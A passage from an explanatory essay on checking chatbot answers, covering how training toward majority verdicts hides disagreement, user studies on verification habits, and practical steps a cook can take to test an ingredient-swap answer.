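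The objection is more serious for the training method. Linked draws don't change the model's probabilities, so a company could still sample with other random numbers in the background and warn the user when the verdicts differ. Training toward the majority verdict makes the verdicts differ less often, so when the majority is wrong, even the company loses this sign of a possible error.

### What one person can do

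In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, participants often verified output that mattered for their work or personal lives but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the fact-checking tools they were given. But some who trusted chatbots checked nothing, or checked an answer only by asking the chatbot that had given it.

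It is still worth a minute for a cook to paste the same question into two or three new conversations with the same chatbot, with any memory feature turned off. If the model's answer is no 30% of the time and yes otherwise, three tries will include both answers 63% of the time. If the answers conflict, she should look further. Three matching answers show only that the model is fairly consistent.

She can then ask what would make the answer false, for example by asking "When would this swap fail?" That question is better than "Are you sure?", which adds pressure but no information. A useful reply would name a condition she can check, such as replacing all the flour or leaving the eggs unchanged. The model may invent a condition, so she should treat the reply as a list of things to look up.

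The best check is a recipe tested with the ingredient she wants to use, such as a cake recipe written for almond flour. If she still wants to make the cranberry cake, she can read the comments under the recipe, which already include Mattina's answer. For an allergy, she should check the label or ask the manufacturer or the guest's doctor instead of repeatedly asking the model.
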